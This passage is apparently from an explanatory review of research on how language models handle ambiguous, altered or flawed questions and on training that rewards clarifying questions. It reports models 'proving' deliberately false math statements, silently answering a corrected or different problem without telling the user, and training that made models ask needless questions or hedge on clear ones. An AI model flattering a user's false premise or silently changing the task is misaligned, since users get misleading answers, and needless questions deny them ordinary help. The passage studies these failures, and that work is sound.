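Larger tests give a better idea of how often models ask for clarification, though the results depend heavily on the task. Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from *AmbigQA*, 575 of them ambiguous. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family, and the newest was GPT-4.1. The highest clarification rate was about 5%, and typically more than 95% of replies contained an answer. But the researchers had asked the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking anything.

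When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones but did noticeably worse on the unambiguous ones. Some of their apparent knowledge of ambiguity is therefore probably a readiness to say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility. A model that called 70% of all questions ambiguous at random would get 70% of the ambiguous ones right. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, with about 90% accuracy on unambiguous questions and 15–27% on ambiguous ones.

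Models ask more often when they work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models could ask for help during simulated office work:

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.2 tended to ask about specific choices, such as whether to use data from the first quarter of the financial or calendar year. Claude asked broader questions, for example about the output format, and never more than one per session. Claude still did better overall, but the models differ in many ways, and asking so few questions may not have contributed to its result. Most first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the task, when an agent may already have done some work based on a wrong assumption.

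A rate above 50% may also not be typical of newer models. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tests models on programming requests with unclear requirements. Nearly all models, including GPT-5, asked fewer questions than the task needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities. Extended reasoning improved the programs but didn't lead models to ask more questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer with it on.

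Conversations with several rounds of clarification are harder still. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most models did reasonably well on the first turn but much worse on the second and third, where they increasingly answered when they should have kept asking questions.

### Altered riddles answered as the familiar version

People have long noticed that a model may answer a slightly changed riddle as if it were the original. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* with 30 pairs of original and altered riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which involves no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

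Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received every riddle ten times, and 100 people received six riddles each.

| | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually distinguished the altered riddles from the originals, but each of the other models treated the altered versions as trick questions in more than a third of its answers to them.

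Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue, and some could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it did better on the original and worse on the altered version. This suggests that pretraining contributes more than human feedback, although the study didn't compare models before and after any stage of training.

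A model that answers the familiar riddle could also be silently correcting an apparent typo. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the original for every one who asks about the altered version, and one of those 1,000 types "Monday" by mistake. Someone who types "Monday" is then equally likely to have meant either riddle. But this explanation only fits changes that people could easily make by accident. Few people would accidentally make the change in another altered riddle, which replaces "has keys but can't open locks" with "has keys and can open locks".

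Even when a question plausibly contains a slip, the best reply would mention it. The researchers asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, which discouraged the models from covering both versions. They also turned off extended reasoning, while the people in the study had no time limit. The models might well do better under ordinary conditions.

### Mistakes in mathematical questions

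Few studies have directly measured how models handle everyday typos. Researchers have more often planted errors in math problems, where they can check whether the model solved the problem as written or a corrected version.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, turned 504 competition problems into false statements. Some of the changes were as small as a typo. In one, "Prove that P(x) has a nonreal root" became "Prove that P(x) has no nonreal root". They then sorted the replies into four groups:

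| Reply | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Disproved the false statement and recovered the original |
| Corrected | Recovered the original without disproving the false statement |
| Detected | Said the statement was false but didn't recover the original |
| Sycophantic | Gave a "proof" of the false statement |

GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it still "proved" 29% of the false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70%. On problems that asked for a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. Some failures therefore reflect a lack of ability, since a model that can't solve a problem is less likely to find the error in the false version. But a lack of ability can't explain the failures on problems GPT-5 could solve.

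Telling models to check the problem first reduced these false proofs, by about 34 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1. But most of the improvement came from models that solved the intended problem without pointing out the mistake. Petrov and colleagues consider it better to correct the user explicitly. Otherwise, someone who miscopied the statement would get a valid proof of a different one and might never learn that their version was false.

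Instructions also mattered in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), where most models rarely criticised a flawed premise unless the prompt told them to look for errors. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) had models continue reasoning that contained planted mistakes. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash worked around an arithmetic error and reached the right answer without pointing out the error.

Models can also "correct" a question that has nothing wrong with it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a question about "interpolation" versions of certain polynomials. In some runs, a model replaced them with the ordinary versions without saying so, which changed the problem. Like the altered riddles, the question resembled something the model had probably seen more often.

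### An essay that blames RLHF

*Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful* argues that human feedback causes such silent repairs. In its example, a problem gives the equation dY/dz = AY, followed by "where" and a large matrix. The writer probably forgot to type "A =" before the matrix. The essay reports that leading models assume the matrix is A and compute an answer without mentioning the assumption, so the reader can't tell that the model had to guess.

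It also describes a question about "stable pairs", a term with at least three definitions in geometry. Of nine models used to check whether the question was well posed, eight listed its defects and asked for clarification. The ninth, running at its highest reasoning effort, chose a standard definition and answered.

The essay's explanation is that raters prefer answers over clarifying questions in almost any context, but it cites no ratings and compares no model before and after RLHF. Its own example also fits the explanation poorly, because eight of the nine models asked for clarification. They were acting as checkers, so the task probably encouraged them to look for defects, but the result still shows that their training hadn't stopped them from asking when the setting called for it.

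The essay's author was promoting a tool that checks mathematical problems and hadn't yet published the full data, but one finding deserves a proper test. Models declined less often when they had to put their final answer in a fixed field than when they answered in free text, even though the field would have accepted a refusal. If this result holds up, a test's format could make models look more willing to guess than they are in conversation.

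### Impossible engineering problems in October 2026

The most recent evidence is from Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other had a changed number or assumption that made it impossible. They didn't warn the models that a problem might be flawed, and they required every reply to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

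One problem describes a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The other numbers imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version says a gauge there measured 2.84 mm downwards. Four models handled it differently:

| Model | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Explained the contradiction and gave no numbers | Cannot solve |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Pointed out the contradiction, then ignored the gauge and solved the rest | Solved |
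| Claude Sonnet 5 | Took the gauge as proof that the end stayed down | Solved |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Built its answer on the gauge reading | Solved |

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 out of 90, but they stated the flaw in all 12 replies and answered a corrected problem in 11. Yang and Wang count these as failures because the status was "solved". For a person reading the whole reply, the replies are closer to a stated assumption and may be more useful than a bare rejection.

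A program that reads only the status could not distinguish Fable's reply from Haiku's. Six of the 11 repairs appeared in a separate field for the model's reason, and the other five only in the ordinary text. AI raters made these classifications, and no human checked them, although numerical checks confirmed which problem each model had solved.

Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain the results. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of a separate set of 25 valid problems than GPT-5.5 did (19 versus 16), but it rejected only seven of the 30 flawed problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected three of the flawed problems, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, rejected 27 or 28. The test can't show whether human feedback contributed to that change.

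The wording of the status also mattered. When the researchers retested four models from one company, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models to describe the defect. Three models rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones, so the new wording didn't simply improve the models' judgment about when to object.

Even when a model mentions a problem, the reader may miss it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to false statements in five languages. When models disagreed with the user, they tended to do so indirectly and mix in some agreement, and a study with 300 people found that such replies may fail to correct the user's belief. This research didn't cover typos or ambiguous questions, but readers could just as easily overlook a polite remark about a likely mistake in their question.

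## Experiments that change the feedback

Testing whether different feedback would make a model handle ambiguity better requires changing only what training rewards. Several researchers have done this, mostly by replacing the single-turn judgement with a label that depends on what happens after the asker replies to a clarifying question.

### Labels assigned after the asker replies

Zhang and colleagues label replies with what they call double-turn preferences. For each question, the procedure is:

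1. A model writes six clarifying questions, and another writes one direct answer.
2. For every answer that annotators recorded, a simulated user who expects that answer replies to each clarifying question.
3. A third model reads the original question, the clarifying question and the user's reply, then gives a final answer.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they expected. The direct answer scores the share of users who expected it.

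The researchers mark the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred, choosing the direct answer if it ties with a clarifying question. They then train the model on these pairs with DPO.

One of their test questions is when "the queen" became queen of England. Three simulated users had Victoria, Elizabeth II and Anne in mind. The trained model asked which queen they meant and, after their replies, answered 20 June 1837, 6 February 1952 and 8 March 1702 respectively. The first two dates matched the recorded answers, but the recorded date for Anne was 1 May 1707. Under the labelling rule, the clarifying question would score 2/3 and the direct answer "6 February 1952" would score 1/3, so the label would favour asking.

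The third answer was arguably right. Anne became queen of England in March 1702, and England and Scotland united as Great Britain on 1 May 1707. Waiting for the asker's reply doesn't remove mistakes in the stored answers.

If the annotators had recorded only Elizabeth's date, a correct direct answer and a successful clarifying question would both score 1, and the method would break the tie in favor of the direct answer. This tie-break is the method's only protection against needless questions, because the scoring doesn't penalize asking.

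The method also creates one simulated user for each recorded answer, however rare that reading is. Suppose 95% of real askers mean Elizabeth and the rest mean Victoria. A direct answer about Elizabeth satisfies one of the two simulated users and scores 0.5, while a good clarifying question scores 1. Training on this label would teach the model to ask, even though a silent guess at p = 0.95 was worth more to the asker under the invented values used earlier.

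Zhang and colleagues designed this procedure so that human raters could follow it, answering the clarifying question and judging the final answer. Their experiment instead used simulated users, played by a trained model during training and by GPT-4 during testing. People supplied only the original questions and the recorded answers. The experiment can show whether labels based on outcomes are useful for training, but not whether raters would produce them reliably.

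### Which questions the models learned to ask

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, first on clarifying questions written by GPT-4 and then with DPO. They tested the models on 1,960 questions from *AmbigQA*, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's answers that users expected, with recall (R), the share of expected answers that the model gave:

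F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When a model asked a clarifying question, an answer counted only if it went to the user who expected it.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then DPO with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then DPO with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
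| Asks or answers, DPO with double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by between 4.4 and 5.6 points, which the paper summarises as a gain of 4–5%.

This comparison doesn't test the researchers' suspicion that single-turn judgements push models from asking towards guessing. The models in the third and fourth rows always asked a clarifying question, so the labels only determined which one was best. The researchers didn't use single-turn labels to train a model that could choose between asking and answering. The single-turn labels also came from Starling, a reward model trained on AI feedback, not directly from human raters.

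Double-turn labels helped more on unambiguous questions, adding about 7 points for each model, compared with 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general.

A less encouraging explanation is that the simulated users gave hints. Each user knew the expected answer, which a real asker doesn't. When asked for the release date of the *Sea of Monsters* film, the trained model asked whether the user meant the 2013 film or the 2022 one. The user chose 2013, and the model correctly answered 7 August 2013. Without asking, a model had answered 26 March 2010. When another user asked who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, the model asked which individual or organisation the user meant. The user replied "The individuals who won", and the model, perhaps helped by the plural, named both Kailash Satyarthi and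 Malala Yousafzai instead of Satyarthi alone.

The researchers discarded replies that contained the whole expected answer, but hints like these could pass that filter. Unlike single-turn labels, training on final answers also rewards questions that draw out hints. Two examples can't show how much of the 7 points came from hints, but a test with real users would remove the problem.

### Whether the models learned when to ask

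The last row of the table is closer to what a chatbot needs, because those models could choose whether to ask a clarifying question. Preference training raised the share of questions on which they asked one from 12–43%, depending on the model, to 56–61%.

The abstract reports a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when clarification is necessary. One of the measures behind this claim counts a direct answer as the right choice only if the question is unambiguous and the model would answer it correctly. A model therefore gets credit for asking for clarification when it doesn't know the answer, even though a real user's reply wouldn't help.

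This measure also counts asking as the right choice for almost every question. About 40% of the test questions were unambiguous, and the models could answer only about a quarter to a third of those correctly. Only roughly one question in ten should therefore get a direct answer, so a model that always asked would score close to 90%. The trained Llama 2 scored 62%, compared with 55% for a version that asked equally often but at random.

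The researchers also compared the models' choices with annotators' labels of which questions were ambiguous. All three trained models agreed with the labels about 54% of the time, only two or three points more often than random choices. Calling every question ambiguous would have been right 60% of the time. For Llama 2, a separate classifier trained only to predict ambiguity reached 59%, although the double-turn model gave slightly better final answers. The models trained on double-turn labels learned to ask more often and ask more useful questions, but learned little about which questions people consider ambiguous.

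### Rewarding a better answer or a better choice

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) also rewards questions for what happens later, but in its tasks the missing detail is a personal preference. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe may be vegetarian. GPT-4 writes an ideal response using a description of the person. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, doesn't get the description, so it has to question another model that plays the person.

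For each combination of person and task, the smaller model holds ten conversations of up to three questions. The researchers keep the conversation that makes GPT-4's response most likely under the original version of the smaller model, and train on its questions. The reward is

log p₀(ideal response | task, conversation)

where p₀ is the probability under that original version. After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

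Some of the improvement wasn't specific to the person. The ideal response also became more likely over successive rounds when the replies came from a different person, though it stayed much less likely than with the right person's replies. The trained model presumably asked about things that matter to many people, such as diet.

Training only on questions made the model worse at answering. To prevent it from asking questions indefinitely, Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on responses it wrote after the best conversations. This preserves the model's ability to answer but doesn't teach it when asking is worthwhile, because the researchers chose the length of each conversation at random and didn't penalize the model for asking.

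Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy describe it, rewards the choice between clarifying and answering. It builds DPO pairs that contrast the two, using conversations in which only some turns need a clarifying question. In a turn that does not need one, the direct answer can be the preferred reply even if a question would have led to the same answer. This depends on someone correctly labelling which turns need clarification, which is the judgement that the double-turn labels were meant to avoid.

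### Training that causes needless questions

The clearest example of overcorrection comes from Ellinger and Groh. They trained a model on questions like "Why can it fly?" About half of the preferred replies covered both possible referents, 30% were hedges (which in this study included conditional answers), and 21% were clarifying questions.

On new ambiguous questions, such as "Why is it sweet?", the share of replies they counted as correct rose from 13% to 96%. But the mix of replies changed much more than the training examples would suggest:

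| Reply to an ambiguous question | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO, simple language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 92% | 4% | 17% |
| Hedge | Few | 36% | 53% |
| Clarifying question | Few | 60% | 31% |

Ellinger and Groh counted every clarifying question as correct, which partly explains the 96%. A model that always asked "Which one?" would have scored 100%. Their stricter standard requires a reply to name all the possible referents and nothing else. About 41% of replies met it after training, up from about 4%.

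The training pairs probably explain why answers became so rare. In each pair, the rejected reply was one of the model's own incorrect replies. Since clarifying questions could never be incorrect and hedges rarely were, nearly all the rejected replies must have been answers. Half the preferred replies were answers too, but DPO also lowers the probability of rejected replies.

The researchers then tested conversations with only one sensible referent, such as one mentioning a helicopter and a drum. The trained model gave about as many correct replies as before, but it asked clarifying questions and hedged noticeably more often in all five test languages. Only 9 of the 1,388 training pairs came from conversations like these, so the model had seen almost no cases where it should just answer. Ellinger and Groh recommend adding more such pairs.

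The training did carry over to another kind of ambiguity. When the researchers asked for definitions of words with several meanings, the share of replies that acknowledged more than one meaning rose from 15% to 98% in French and from 7% to almost 100% in Russian. But for English requests for simple language, the share fell from 64% to 61%.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) shows how examples of questions that look ambiguous but aren't can help. Of the about 3,900 conversations in its dataset, 821 end with such a question. In one, a user who has said they work in the Northeast division asks about the services of "this division". The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward or preference pairs, to teach a small model whether to ask a clarifying question and what to say.

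The best version classified 96.6% of the test questions correctly. It outperformed much larger models that had only received instructions, which tended to ask too often or too rarely. When He and colleagues removed the misleading examples from the training data, accuracy fell sharply on questions near the boundary.

That boundary isn't entirely clear even to people. When two of the researchers independently labelled 80 questions, they disagreed on four, all among the 20 that looked ambiguous but supposedly weren't. Clear questions made up 73% of the test set, so a model that never asked would have been right 73% of the time, which is still far below the 96.6%.

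### Putting a price on a question

A reward can also discourage needless questions by including a penalty for every question. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping conversations, the penalty is a tenth of the reward for a right answer. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, to imitate an ideal questioner that knew which item the customer wanted. They then compared three kinds of reinforcement learning, each starting from the resulting model.

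BACE, the paper's own method, separates writing questions and answers from choosing between them. The imitation model writes both a question and an answer at each turn, and a small additional model predicts how much reward each will lead to. Training changes only the additional model, so a badly timed question doesn't alter how questions are written. The other two methods, GRPO and ArCHer, also change the model that writes.

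| Model | Average reward | Ideal result, two questions needed | Ideal result, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.486 | 2% | 2% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 86% | 48% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66% | 25% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62% | 20% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 56% |

An "ideal result" means the model asked as many questions as the ideal questioner and then named the right item. The last column is based on just 48 conversations, and some of those could not be settled even with the maximum number of questions allowed.

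Without extra training, the model asked a question in 52% of the conversations that didn't need one and asked none in 74% of the conversations that did. Many of its questions were offers to add an item to the basket. It would have scored higher, at 0.584, if it had never asked a question.

The average rewards suggest that reinforcement learning added little beyond imitating good examples. Imitation almost matched BACE, and the other two methods did worse than the model they started from. In one of GRPO's five training runs, the model largely stopped asking a second question. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it rewards a redundant question as much as a useful one in the same conversation.

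The experiment is less informative about when to ask than it first appears. Each model received a list of the items the customer could mean, and the list contained only one item in conversations that needed no question. Trained models could therefore tell whether to ask from the length of the list. BACE followed nearly the same rule throughout, asking while more than one item remained.

The 0.1 penalty for asking a question hardly affected that rule either, because it outweighs the question's benefit only when one item is more than 95% likely. A better test of such penalties would include cases where one item is that likely.

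Pranav M R and colleagues limited the number of questions instead of charging for them. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details, and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them from a simulated user. In the simplest version, the reward was the share of hidden details in the model's final description:

reward = details recovered / details hidden

During training, the model could ask one question per hidden detail. An unnecessary question wasn't penalised directly, but it left one fewer chance to recover a hidden detail.

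With simulated users who answered everything, the original model recovered 28% of the hidden details and the trained one 78%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 15% and 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. When the researchers let the trained model decide when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details.

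The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might leave before the last question. They expected this version to ask the most valuable questions first, but it did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones.

In the study with 76 people, the price of asking depended on how the researchers measured it:

| Average per image | Original model | Trained model |
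|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

Participants answered 43% fewer questions and finished 18% sooner with the trained model, but read and wrote 37% more words. A reward penalty of 0.1 per question would be the same however long the question was, so a model could learn to pack several requests into one. Participants also decided when to stop, so they may have answered fewer questions because they had got what they needed or because the longer questions put them off. They got closer to the reference images, which favours the first explanation.

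### Disagreement between models as a signal

Some researchers have tried to label ambiguous questions without asking people at all. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, have several language models answer the same question and group the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the disagreement is

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when all the models agree. A question counts as potentially unclear when E reaches 0.45. With five models and natural logarithms, four answers of "Spain" and one of "Australia" give 0.50, so a single dissenter would be enough. The best clarifying question is the one whose answer reduces E the most.

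This signal can be wrong in two ways. Models may disagree about how many people attended the 2023 women's football final because they don't know the answer, even though the question has only one reading. They may also all answer "Spain" to the World Cup question because they learned the same association, so E is zero and the ambiguity goes unnoticed. Yang and colleagues reduce both risks by asking another model whether the question leaves out important information, and using one more model to decide when the two signals conflict. But these extra models won't help if they all miss the same ambiguity as the original ones.

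A single model is then trained on the labels, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. Because no person judges the replies, this avoids any bias raters may have against clarifying questions, but it also means nobody checks whether a real user would want the question.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning on checked answers can also reward a model for stating how likely it is to be right. Researchers at MIT, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), have a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is

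c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards correctness, and the second, known as the Brier score, penalizes misplaced confidence. At a confidence of q = 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.99 and an incorrect one scores −0.81.

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². At p = 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 100% earns 0.40 and stating 50% earns 0.45. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. It can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, because that earns 0.

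The researchers report that this reward made models much better calibrated without reducing their accuracy, including on kinds of questions not seen in training. Ordinary rewards for correct answers made calibration worse.

This addresses uncertainty about the facts directly, because the model has to estimate whether its answer matches the stored one. If the question is ambiguous, the answer may also fail to match because the model chose a different reading. A single number, like the confidence scores that Leng and colleagues added to answers, can't separate these two kinds of doubt, and the reward gives the model no reason to tell them apart.

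The reward still favours guessing over asking. A clarifying question contains no answer, so c is 0 and the highest possible reward is 0, which requires a stated confidence of 0. A guess at p = 0.7 earns 0.49 on average if the model is calibrated. To encourage questions like "Which sport do you mean?", the reward would have to depend on the next turn too, as it does in the clarification experiments.

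### Simulated users, short answers and typos

Nearly all the experiments that reward clarification use simulated users, who are more cooperative than people and so make clarifying questions look easier to answer than they are. The simulated user in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shop always gives the exact value of the attribute it is asked about, and never replies that it doesn't know the brand. The simulated users in the *AmbigQA* experiment always had one expected answer. But a real person may have no particular reading in mind. For example, someone might ask when the first Harry Potter film came out. If the model asks whether she means the premiere or the general release, she may have to ask what the difference is.

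The *AmbigQA* experiment also measured success by matching short answers such as names and dates. Matching is harder for essays, which can satisfy an asker only partly or be useful under several readings of the question. Pranav M R and colleagues came closer to measuring partial success by scoring separate details in an image description. They still assumed that the user had a complete picture in mind from the start, and their human participants did have one in front of them. People who are still deciding what they want might prefer to see a rough version first and correct it.

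When answers are short, it is also easy to leave out what may be the best reply, one that covers several interpretations at once. Zhang and colleagues compared only single answers with clarifying questions. They left out replies like "Spain in women's football, Australia in men's cricket", which answers people who meant either one without another turn. If such replies are never among the candidates in training, a preference for clarifying questions over guesses can't show that people need to be asked what they meant.

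None of the experiments tested whether a model that had learned to ask more clarifying questions would also start asking about harmless typos. In one training example that Zhang and colleagues generated, the user asks who played Thanos in "gardians of the galaxy", and the clarifying question is about whether the user means the voice actor or the physical performer, not about the misspelling.

Their method could be adapted to typos that do change the meaning. For "Who was US president in 1693?", one simulated user could have mistyped 1963 and another could mean 1693. The researchers would have to weight the users by how common each case is, because equal weights would greatly exaggerate how many people mean 1693. They would also have to include a reply that covers both years, which should score higher than a clarifying question under almost any penalty for asking, because it needs no second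 turn.
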